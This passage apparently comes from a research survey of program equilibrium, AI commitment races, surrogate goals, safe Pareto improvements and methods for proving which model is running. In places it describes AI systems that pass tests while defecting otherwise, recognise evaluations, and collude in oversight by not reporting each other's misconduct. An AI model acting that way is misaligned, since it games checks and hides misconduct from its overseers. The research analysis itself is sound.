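As long as ε is below 2/3, this is highest when *q* = 1, so the rival does best to cooperate. Equivalently, 1 − ε must be above 1/3, the minimum discount factor for cooperation in the repeated game. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each simulation corresponds to an earlier round of the repeated game.

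Unlike FairBot, this program can lose to a defector. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates 5% of the time with a program that always defects, and gets −0.05 on average. But it works with programs that nobody can interpret, including neural networks, because it only has to run them. It depends on the other program behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so with ε = 0.05 each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of simulations may grow without end. Simulating only one randomly chosen player may not give enough information. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each give all three players 3 or keep 8, so defecting gains 5. If player 2 defects, player 3's retaliation takes away 3 of that gain, and player 1 can take away another 3, which makes defecting unprofitable. But if player 1 simulates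 only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 was retaliating against player 3, and so doesn't know whom to punish.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players at each earlier round, by running their programs with numbers removed from the start of the sequence. The simulations always end because each one starts from an earlier round. The simulations also show who defected first. If the programs store results instead of recomputing them, the expected running time is finite.

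With shared random numbers, these programs can support any outcome that the players could reach together and that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Without shared numbers, they cannot support all of these outcomes. In another of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, but if the other two both hire lawyers, all three get 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect this three quarters of the time, but independently, so both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The defector then gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. The other possible punishment, defecting in return, still leaves it with about 10.66. If shared numbers led the other two to hire lawyers in exactly the cases where it defects, it would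 get only 9.25.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem. Each player's payoff in that game is the sum of separate effects of each player's action, and Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs don't need shared random numbers in any game of this kind.

### When programs learn only part of the truth

So far each program has had the other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues ask how much cooperation remains when programs know less. They use the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and a library of eight programs. Two always take the same action, two are FairBot and its mirror image, and the other four include one that simulates its opponent. Instead of its opponent's code, each program receives a signal that assigns a probability to each of the eight programs it might be facing.

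Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. Caution is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. Suppose FairBot's signal gives a 50% chance that its opponent is another FairBot, 35% that it is an unconditional cooperator and 15% that it is an unconditional defector. FairBot would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 85%, so it cooperates at caution 0.8 and defects at 0.9.

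Duclaux and colleagues tested two kinds of signal. Programs are harder to tell apart under behavioural signals if they act alike against most opponents, and under syntactic signals if their code is similar. For both kinds, full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. At caution 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, and a fully cooperative one appears at 0.48. At caution 0.5, the threshold is 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At caution 1, programs need full transparency to cooperate.

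These numbers are for a small library of programs, and they depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. In some pairings, the result depends on whether a program can prove, within its own limit on proof length, that another program's proof search of about the same length has failed. The thresholds rest on the assumption that it cannot. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

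A high transparency score does not help if the missing information is what matters. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, the equilibria without randomizing have the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. In their example, programs are judged by how they behave on a set of tests, and a player can submit one that passes every test and defects on everything else. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program cannot tell a test from the real game. They note that AI systems that recognise when they are being evaluated raise the same concern.

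### Private information

Players who can read each other's programs may still not know each other's payoffs. For example, a seller may not know how much a buyer values a house. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to such cases. Outcomes must then also be incentive compatible, which means that no player can gain by acting as if its private information were different.

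Private information can rule out the best outcomes. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation will sometimes fail to trade even when both could gain. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows that players can do better if their commitments also control what they disclose. For example, suppose a state could avoid a war by proving how strong its army is, but the proof would also show its rival where to attack. If the state could only disclose unconditionally, it would keep quiet. With a conditional device, it could disclose its strength only if the rival's device commits the rival to settle peacefully after seeing the proof.

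DiGiovanni and Clifton address the objection that such conditions are unnecessary, since players who can reveal information unconditionally often choose to do so. They give examples in which conditional disclosure allows a fully efficient outcome but unconditional disclosure does not.

### Language models as readers and authors

Language models may be able to judge a program that is too complicated for formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

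| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, answering directly | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Scrambling the names made little difference to the better models, which suggests they followed the code's logic rather than the labels. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

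This level of accuracy might be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a reader cooperates with any program that it judges cooperative, and is right with probability *a*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, submitting a cooperative program yields 3*a* − 1 on average, and submitting a defecting one yields 3(1 − *a*). Cooperating yields more if *a* is above two thirds. At 88%, a cooperative program gets 1.64 and a defecting one gets 0.36. But this calculation assumes that errors are accidental. The programs in the test were not written to cause misjudgments, and a rival that could try thousands of variants might find a defecting program that the model nearly always judges cooperative.

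Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs. Two agents met ten times, and each time both submitted a program to play ten rounds of a game. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents gained little over their opponents, and all three types scored best when paired with a cooperative agent. The researchers then simulated a population in which successful types became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

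The experiment is only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each program played ten rounds and could respond to what its opponent did in earlier rounds. Programs that examined the opponent's code were most common at the first meeting and then became much rarer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple strategies like tit for tat, which work without reading code. The agents still used the opponent's last program when writing their next one, and only about 10% of later programs showed no response to it.

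In this setting, agents can read the submitted program, but the model that wrote it remains opaque. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models write strategies as code because one agent can make little sense of the millions of parameters in another's neural network. A commitment made this way covers only the decisions that the model leaves to the program.

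In Glass, each player writes a strategy in plain language instead of code, and a language model reads both strategies and decides whether the first player splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Of the nine strategies in the first tournament, those that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. Sharing required little sacrifice in this game, because a player gained about five times as much from being shared with as they gave up by sharing. One strategy shared only with recipients who would share with it. Two copies of this strategy could follow it consistently by both sharing or both taking, and the model chose sharing. Plain language makes cooperation much less sensitive to wording than exact matching does, but players then depend on the judgment of the model that interprets their strategies.

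### Good and bad equilibria

The main objection to program equilibrium is that it allows too many outcomes. Readable programs make cooperation possible but do not ensure that players choose it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomize remains an equilibrium, however much information the programs have about each other. For example, two players who submit programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

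Other equilibria are new and unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 could submit a program that accepts only a lottery in which both players cooperate one time in three and only player 2 cooperates otherwise. Player 1 gets 2.67 on average and player 2 gets 0. If player 2's program refuses, player 1's program defects and player 2 gets at most 0, so player 2 gains nothing by refusing.

Readable programs can also make empty threats credible. In the threat game from the first section, the threatener could submit a program that carries out the threat whenever the target refuses. Because the program makes the final move, the threatener can no longer back down after a refusal, so the target's best reply is a program that gives in. The target could instead submit a program that always refuses, and the threatener's best reply would then be to back down. Both pairs of programs are program equilibria.

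Cooperation between the players may be bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues point out that when shops promise to match any competitor's price, each does best by charging the monopoly price. Duclaux and colleagues have AI oversight in mind, where developers use some AI systems to check others. If each system would gain by reporting misconduct, but all prefer that none report it, cooperating means colluding. In that case, developers may want to keep transparency between the systems below the threshold.

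Some evidence suggests that players would reach cooperation. With full transparency, the library of eight programs has equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, starting from many random mixtures, and every population ended in full cooperation. This happened largely because FairBot does as well as a defector when it meets defectors, and better when it meets other FairBots, so it can spread. With a larger library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

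Players who submit a program once, for high stakes, have no such process to guide them, and their programs can clash even when both are designed to protect cooperation. In Glass's tournament, two such strategies took from each other because one did not share with any player who was generous to exploiters, and the other did not share with any player who would take from an unconditionally generous one.

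The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an unusually easy case because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. Barasz and colleagues note that in games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot leave the players' bargaining problem unsolved. If each player submits a program that accepts only that player's favorite split and punishes everything else, both programs will punish.

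## When both sides commit: timing, collision and safer commitments

Schelling described a similar clash between two commitments in 1956, using letters instead of programs. In his example, everyone in a culture treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer and a seller who know each other's limits would each hurry to make a final offer with those words, because the other could then only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then the other side may have signed an incompatible offer, in which case the sale fails.

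The risk grows with the delivery time. If each side signs at a random moment in a ten-day period and letters take two days, the two sides sign within two days of each other 36% of the time. If letters take one day, they sign within one day of each other 19% of the time.

AI systems could face a similar delay. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives an example in which two systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could instead make their demands revocable if they clash. But a rival that knows this can demand a lot and wait for the other side to give way, so each has a reason to keep its own demand unconditional.

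Schelling observed that a party may gain from being unable to receive messages, as long as the other side knows about it. A commitment can't deter someone who will never learn of it, so the other side has to hold back to avoid a stalemate. A party that doesn't recognise the other side's way of making a binding promise has the same advantage.

### Dividing a pie of 100

Suppose two players have to divide 100. Each either stays flexible or commits to taking 70. Two flexible players split evenly, and a flexible player who meets a committed one accepts the remaining 30. If both commit, they cannot agree, and each gets nothing. The row player's payoff comes first.

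| | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Commit** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

This is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

A player who is sure that the other will commit does better to stay flexible, for 30 rather than 0. A player who is sure that the other will stay flexible does better to commit, for 70 rather than 50. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one player commits, and each player prefers to be that one. If neither can go first, they may randomize instead. Let *p* be the probability that the other player commits. Committing yields 70(1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible yields 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p*. A player is willing to randomize only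 if these are equal:

70 − 70*p* = 50 − 20*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4.

Each player commits 40% of the time, so they collide 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Each expects 70 × 0.6 = 42, which is 8 less than if neither could commit.

Larger demands make matters worse because they give each player more reason to commit. A player who commits to a larger demand gets more from a flexible opponent, and leaves that opponent with less to lose by committing too. If players could commit only to demanding 60, each would commit 20% of the time and expect to get 48. If they could commit only to demanding 90, each would commit 80% of the time, they would collide 64% of the time, and each would expect to get only 18.

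### When impasse is hard to avoid

The economist Vincent Crawford gave the first formal account of such collisions in 1982. In his model, as Dutta (2011) explains in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, each side announces a demand before it knows how much it would lose by backing down, and then learns only its own loss. Each hopes to be bound by its demand while the other is free to back down. If a large loss is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

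In a 2008 model by the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, and both sides try to commit to demanding everything. To see why, suppose that attempts succeed half the time, that two uncommitted players split 100 evenly, and that the other side is trying to commit to demanding all of it. A player who stays flexible gets 0 if the other side's attempt succeeds and 50 if it fails, for an average of 25. A player who also demands everything still gets 0 if the other side's attempt succeeds, but if it fails, the player gets 100 if their own attempt succeeds and 50 if it doesn't, for an overall average of 37.5. Both sides therefore try to commit, and a quarter of the time both attempts succeed and neither side gets anything.

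This result depends on each side being equally likely to be bound by its demand, however greedy the demand is. Dutta finds much less conflict when the penalty for backing down can be anything from zero to more than the whole pie, and both sides learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedy demand then makes the other side less willing to concede, as in Dutta's model of partial commitment. If both sides face the same uncertain penalty, they never reach an impasse in equilibrium.

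People's commitments also collide less often than the more pessimistic models predict. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) had pairs play an Ultimatum Game over 12 euros in which the proposer got 2 euros if the responder rejected the offer. In one version, both players could first commit to a minimum share. Both tended to commit to about half, although in theory the responder should have demanded 10 euros and the proposer should not have committed. In later rounds, these pairs wasted almost no money, while pairs who could not commit still lost money to rejected offers.

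The obvious equal split probably helped. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders committed in the same way whether or not they knew of the proposer's commitment. People may therefore avoid collisions because they share an idea of fairness rather than because they try to avoid them.

### Commitment races

AI systems might not share such an idea. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that they may also hurry to commit before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to a credible threat itself unless it has a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore set the terms. Being first depends on what each agent knows rather than on clock time,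 since a commitment works if the other agent learns of it before making its own.

More thought would help an agent choose a better commitment, but while it is thinking, it may discover that a rival has already committed. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit sooner than would be best for both.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems modify themselves to punish bullying, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other objects to any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, about 67 for A and 33 for B.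 If A insists on 67 and B insists on 50, each sees the other as a bully, and they fight over the 17 units by which their demands exceed the total.

Kokotajlo answers three objections. One is that a capable system would not make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early pushes systems to decide before they are wise enough to see the danger. The pie game gives this reply some support, because its players understand the risk perfectly and still collide 16% of the time.

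Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. Such fights also happen among people, especially where no authority governs them. The third objection is that a system gullible enough to join the race would also fall for other "act now" arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not rely on it, and is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

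A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, first argued that an agent could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. That left a proposal for keeping small overlaps between commitments from turning into disasters.

### Choosing what to know

A 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, treats the period before two agents are fully committed as part of the game. Each agent eventually commits to a program that determines what it demands and what it does if bargaining fails. Bargaining starts once both agents know which program the other has committed to. Until then, each agent can do any of three things at any moment.

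An agent can make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without settling on one. For example, it could commit never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory. This lets it influence its rival early and decide the details after it has learned more.

An agent can also open or close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, such as a server that both agents trust. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that accepts an even split but no less, and cannot yet prove her commitment to it. Meanwhile, Bob might lock in a demand for 70, expecting her to adapt. If Alice visibly closes her channel until her own commitment is ready, Bob can't influence her by committing early. He would get 50 by accepting an even split and nothing by insisting on 70. The danger is that Bob may close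 his channel too, and then neither will know what the other has locked in.

Finally, an agent can prepare, by thinking about strategy or developing new ways to commit.

The agents' beliefs about each other's early commitments may be wrong, so the model does not assume that they reach an equilibrium. In the pie game, the 16% collision rate requires each player to know that the other commits 40% of the time. If each thought the figure was 20%, committing would seem to yield 56 and staying flexible 46, so both would commit and collide every time. Players who meet repeatedly can correct such a mistake, as the people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment may have done, but agents that lock in a single high-stakes commitment cannot.

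The model leaves out private information, reputation and partly credible commitments. It also leaves out the choices of developers, who could make a collision more or less likely through training.

### Demands that soften

Limited retaliation can make a collision damaging instead of fatal. A reader's comment on the 2026 post suggests that each side commit to taking 51% and to retaliating only within limits. Each side would destroy whatever the other took above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own share fell short of 51. If both sides took 50, each would end up with 47.

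The extra half-points are meant to deter greedy demands. Without them, a player could demand 70 at no risk, because it would get 70 from a timid opponent and still keep 49 against a firm one. But the half-points also mean that the rule works only when the overlap between demands is small. If both players demanded 60, each would get 20, and if both demanded 67, neither would get anything.

Making collisions less damaging also makes commitment more tempting. If a collision in the pie game paid each player 20 instead of 0, each would commit two thirds of the time, so they would collide 44% of the time. Each would expect about 37, less than the 42 they expected when a collision paid nothing.

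Commitments that expire are more promising. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) find that two sides who take turns making offers, and can make new commitments each round, agree immediately. The side that responds first has a slight advantage. It gets about 53% of the pie when the discount factor is 0.9, there are many possible rounds and the costs of committing are negligible. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) shows that when commitments instead last until they lapse at random, the two sides start with incompatible demands and agree only once one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster.

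In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), both sides can announce new demands after each deadlock. If they always abandon a plan that both would like to change, they agree at once. Otherwise they may start with extreme demands and soften them over time. In all these models, each side has to believe that the other's commitment will hold until it is due to expire and will then end.

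### Committing to a procedure

Two sides could also commit to a way of settling the dispute rather than to a share. The version of Clifton's research agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted online describes a "careful commitment", in which an agent commits to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular split. In the pie game, players who each expect 42 from randomizing should both prefer any split that gives each of them between 42 and 58.

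The two sides still have to propose the same split. If one uses the Nash solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, or if they estimate the payoffs slightly differently, both carry out their threats. Clifton therefore suggests committing to a longer procedure, such as alternating offers. Each side must then be able to show that it will follow the procedure to the end and accept the result, even if it would have done better by fighting.

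Deciding what the procedure has to improve on is harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that each player may expect the other to give way. If each expects 70, no division of 100 will satisfy both. Each also has a reason to claim such confidence even if it lacks it.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal avoids this disagreement because it leaves each side's bargaining position alone and changes only what happens when a threat is carried out. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could make his agent care as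 much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, she still loses $100, but Bob loses nothing.

In that example, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by choosing a surrogate that is slightly easier to threaten, or by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat.

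Alice must believe the agent will treat the two threats alike. She has reason to doubt this, because Bob would like his agent to ignore a threat that cannot hurt him. If she suspects the agent will ignore it, she will go back to threatening the advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could behave in this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and compared how often the models gave in to each. Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three prompts: one to detect a threat to burn money, one to translate it into the ordinary threat, and one to ask for a decision. The model making the decision saw only the translated threat, so it could not reason that refusing would be harmless.

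The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. When money might be burned but no one had made a threat, it changed the models' choices by 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiment used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which newer models have since surpassed. It showed that a developer can build the behaviour, but did not test whether a threatener could verify it. The three-prompt design might make verification easier, since an outsider could check that the deciding step gets no information about which kind of threat it faces. The outsider would also need to know that Bob cannot bypass the system.

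The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. Caring about the surrogate gives an agent a reason to keep its demands moderate, but only if it cares before it sets them. A developer's sensible rule that an AI system must not change its values without human approval could also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when nobody was available to approve it.

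### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been without the change, no matter how they would have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduce the concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country has a representative who decides whether to demand the desert or yield it.

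By default both countries raise armies, because an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5 while the armed one gets 5. If both then demand the desert, they go to war. The countries could instead order their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first and Bobbesia's second.

| | With armies | Representatives' scores without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
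|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives' scores are the same with and without armies, so they have no reason to play differently. The countries need to assume only that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to predict how often the representatives will clash. For example, in the equilibrium where both randomize, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. Replacing war with a harmless clash raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

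The pie game shows why the representatives must keep treating a collision as a disaster. If a collision actually led to an even split but the players still acted as if it left them with nothing, each would get 50 on average. When the players knew that collisions were milder, they committed more often and did worse as a result.

Each country must make its order conditional on the other's, or one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Both must also be able to see that the representatives are bound by these orders and care about the artificial scores. Otherwise, Aliceland could gain by secretly telling its representative that a clash is harmless. The representative would then always demand the desert, and if Bobbesia's representative still demanded it a quarter of the time, Aliceland would average 1.75.

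Sauerberg and Oesterheld remove the need for artificial scores by changing the real payoffs. In their version of Chicken, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never normally do it.

The players first agree on what they will do for each pair of words, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve". If only player 1 writes "dare", for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays player 2 3, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they clash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve, for an average payoff of −2.

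Every payoff moves to halfway between its old value and 5, so the incentives keep the same proportions. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each writes "dare" one time in six, as often as it would have dared in the original game, but expects 3.83 instead of 2.67. Each player has to trust the other to act and pay as agreed, but whether the other does so is easier to check than what a representative cares about. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also looks for improvements based on promises whose breach would show in the players' actions.

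Programs that read each other can also renegotiate. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), if both programs allow renegotiation and their original plans would lead to a bad outcome, each proposes an outcome that is better for both. They adopt it if their proposals match, and otherwise follow their original plans. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this can leave every agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely.

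In the pie game, that would guarantee each player 30 after a collision. But players who counted on this guarantee would never do worse by committing to 70 than by staying flexible, so both might commit and end up with little more than 30 each. The Center therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. An agent would have to show that its demands are the same as they would be without renegotiation. The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, since 40 is left to divide after each has received 30.

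The Center thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but that the systems or their developers could rule these improvements out by mistake. Its informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements.

### Refusing to look at a threat

Leskelä suggests that commitments to cooperate are easier to verify than threats, because the target of a threat may refuse to look at the evidence. The games in the first section partly support this. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma gain from seeing each other's promises, so both want to look. The target in the threat game would rather not see the threatener's penalty, and a threatener who knows the target will not look has no reason to accept a penalty.

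However, refusing to look is a risky defence. If the threatener has already committed, it will carry out the threat, and the target will lose 3. A target may also give in on suspicion, even if it thinks the threat probably isn't real. Some evidence is hard to avoid, such as a public announcement or a small demonstration of harm.

A target that closes its channel also misses promises, because it can't tell what a message contains without reading it. A trusted intermediary could pass on promises and hold back threats, but some commitments are both a promise and a threat. A commitment to accept exactly half is a promise to a rival who agrees that half is fair, and a threat to one who believes it deserves two thirds. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that the transparency that lets AI systems verify cooperative commitments may also make aggressive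 ones more attractive.

A commitment can also be hard to check even when the other side is willing to look. Alice would be glad to inspect Bob's surrogate goal, since she loses nothing if it is genuine. But she would have to judge how his agent will respond to threats that nobody has made yet.

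## How an AI system could prove what it will do

Bob could try to reassure Alice by giving her his agent's source code, but the agent might not follow that code. For example, two robots might each have one button for cooperating and another for defecting. They exchange programs, and each program presses the cooperate button if the other one will. In theory this is a program equilibrium, but exchanging programs doesn't show that either one controls its robot's arm. A robot could hand over one program and run another, or run the disclosed program and ignore its output.

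Even a program that does control the system can produce the wrong action if its inputs are wrong. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two cars at a crossing. A shared signal tells one car to stop and the other to go, either fast or with caution. A car told to go with caution gets a payoff of 6 if it obeys and 7 if it goes fast, since the other car has stopped. Each owner could inspect the other car's program and confirm that it obeys the signal. But an owner would gain by altering their own car's sensor so that it reads "caution" as "fast", and the program would still pass inspection.

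To be believed, an AI system has to show that the model the other side examined is the one running, that this model will act as promised when the time comes, and that nothing outside the model, such as its owner, a filter or a faulty sensor, will change the result. Most methods help with only one of these.

Leskelä proposes that a good method for making commitments credible should be able to express many kinds of commitment, work for AI systems of many designs, and add little burden compared with what the parties gain from an agreement. Leskelä considers systems that can read each other, central arbitrators, networks of trust, automatic devices, delegates and reputation, and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. For example, an automatic device can be easy to understand, but it can't express a complicated contract.

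### Checking which model is running

Someone who uses an AI model over the internet normally sees only its name and its replies. The provider could substitute a cheaper model or change the model's hidden instructions without telling anyone.

The easiest way to check which model a service is running is to ask questions that different models answer differently. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers. A model that answers "petrichor" when most others answer "lavender" will usually give the same answer again. Of 96 online services, 92 appeared to be running the model they claimed. One had substituted another model, one seemed to be using different reasoning settings, and the mismatches in the other two were unexplained. But *AEX* (2026) cites a study in which about 46% of services failed a similar check. This kind of check is too weak for a high-stakes commitment,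 because a provider that recognised the questions could send only those to the genuine model.

A trusted execution environment provides stronger evidence. It is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's operating system cannot read or alter. The other side can check what is running there through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the code in the sealed area.
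2. It signs the fingerprint, along with a fresh random number from the other side, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

The random number prevents the owner from presenting an old report as a new one. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which the method slowed NVIDIA's Hopper chips by no more than 7%.

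Attestation also has weaknesses. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extracted secrets from sealed areas by observing timing or patterns of memory use. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the method only moves trust to the chip maker, because the other side has to rely on its keys and firmware. Two companies might accept that, but a state might not if the chips come from a rival's ally. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so a sealed area can run a treacherous model as securely as an honest one.

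### Proofs that hide the model

If an agent's owner hands over the model, its instructions and any random numbers it used, the other side can rerun the model and compare the replies, but most owners want to keep the model secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, and it does not depend on a chip maker's honesty.

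In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that applies this idea to large language models. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one high-end graphics chip can process about 110 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Across test runs, generating proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model normally. At the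 heaviest load, it took about 94 times as much.

That is slow for everyday use but much faster than an earlier system cited in *DiFR* (2025), which needed 44 minutes per token for a model with only 7 billion parameters. Hiding the weights doesn't seem to take up most of the time. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that doesn't hide them, and for some models it takes about as long per token as FlashProve after adjusting for size, though the two ran on different hardware.

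FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and covers only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Ordinary services use different arithmetic, and small rounding differences can change a reply. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every token. This mismatch may matter less for commitments than for chatbots, since an agent could switch to the provable version for the one decision it needs to prove.

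Song's system works with ordinary arithmetic by checking random samples of the calculation. If half of the calculation is wrong, each sample has an even chance of missing the error, so ten samples all miss it about once in a thousand attempts. A dishonest provider could make many attempts in private and publish only a proof that passes. The system therefore takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the process, which keeps the chance of successful cheating at about one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ attempts.

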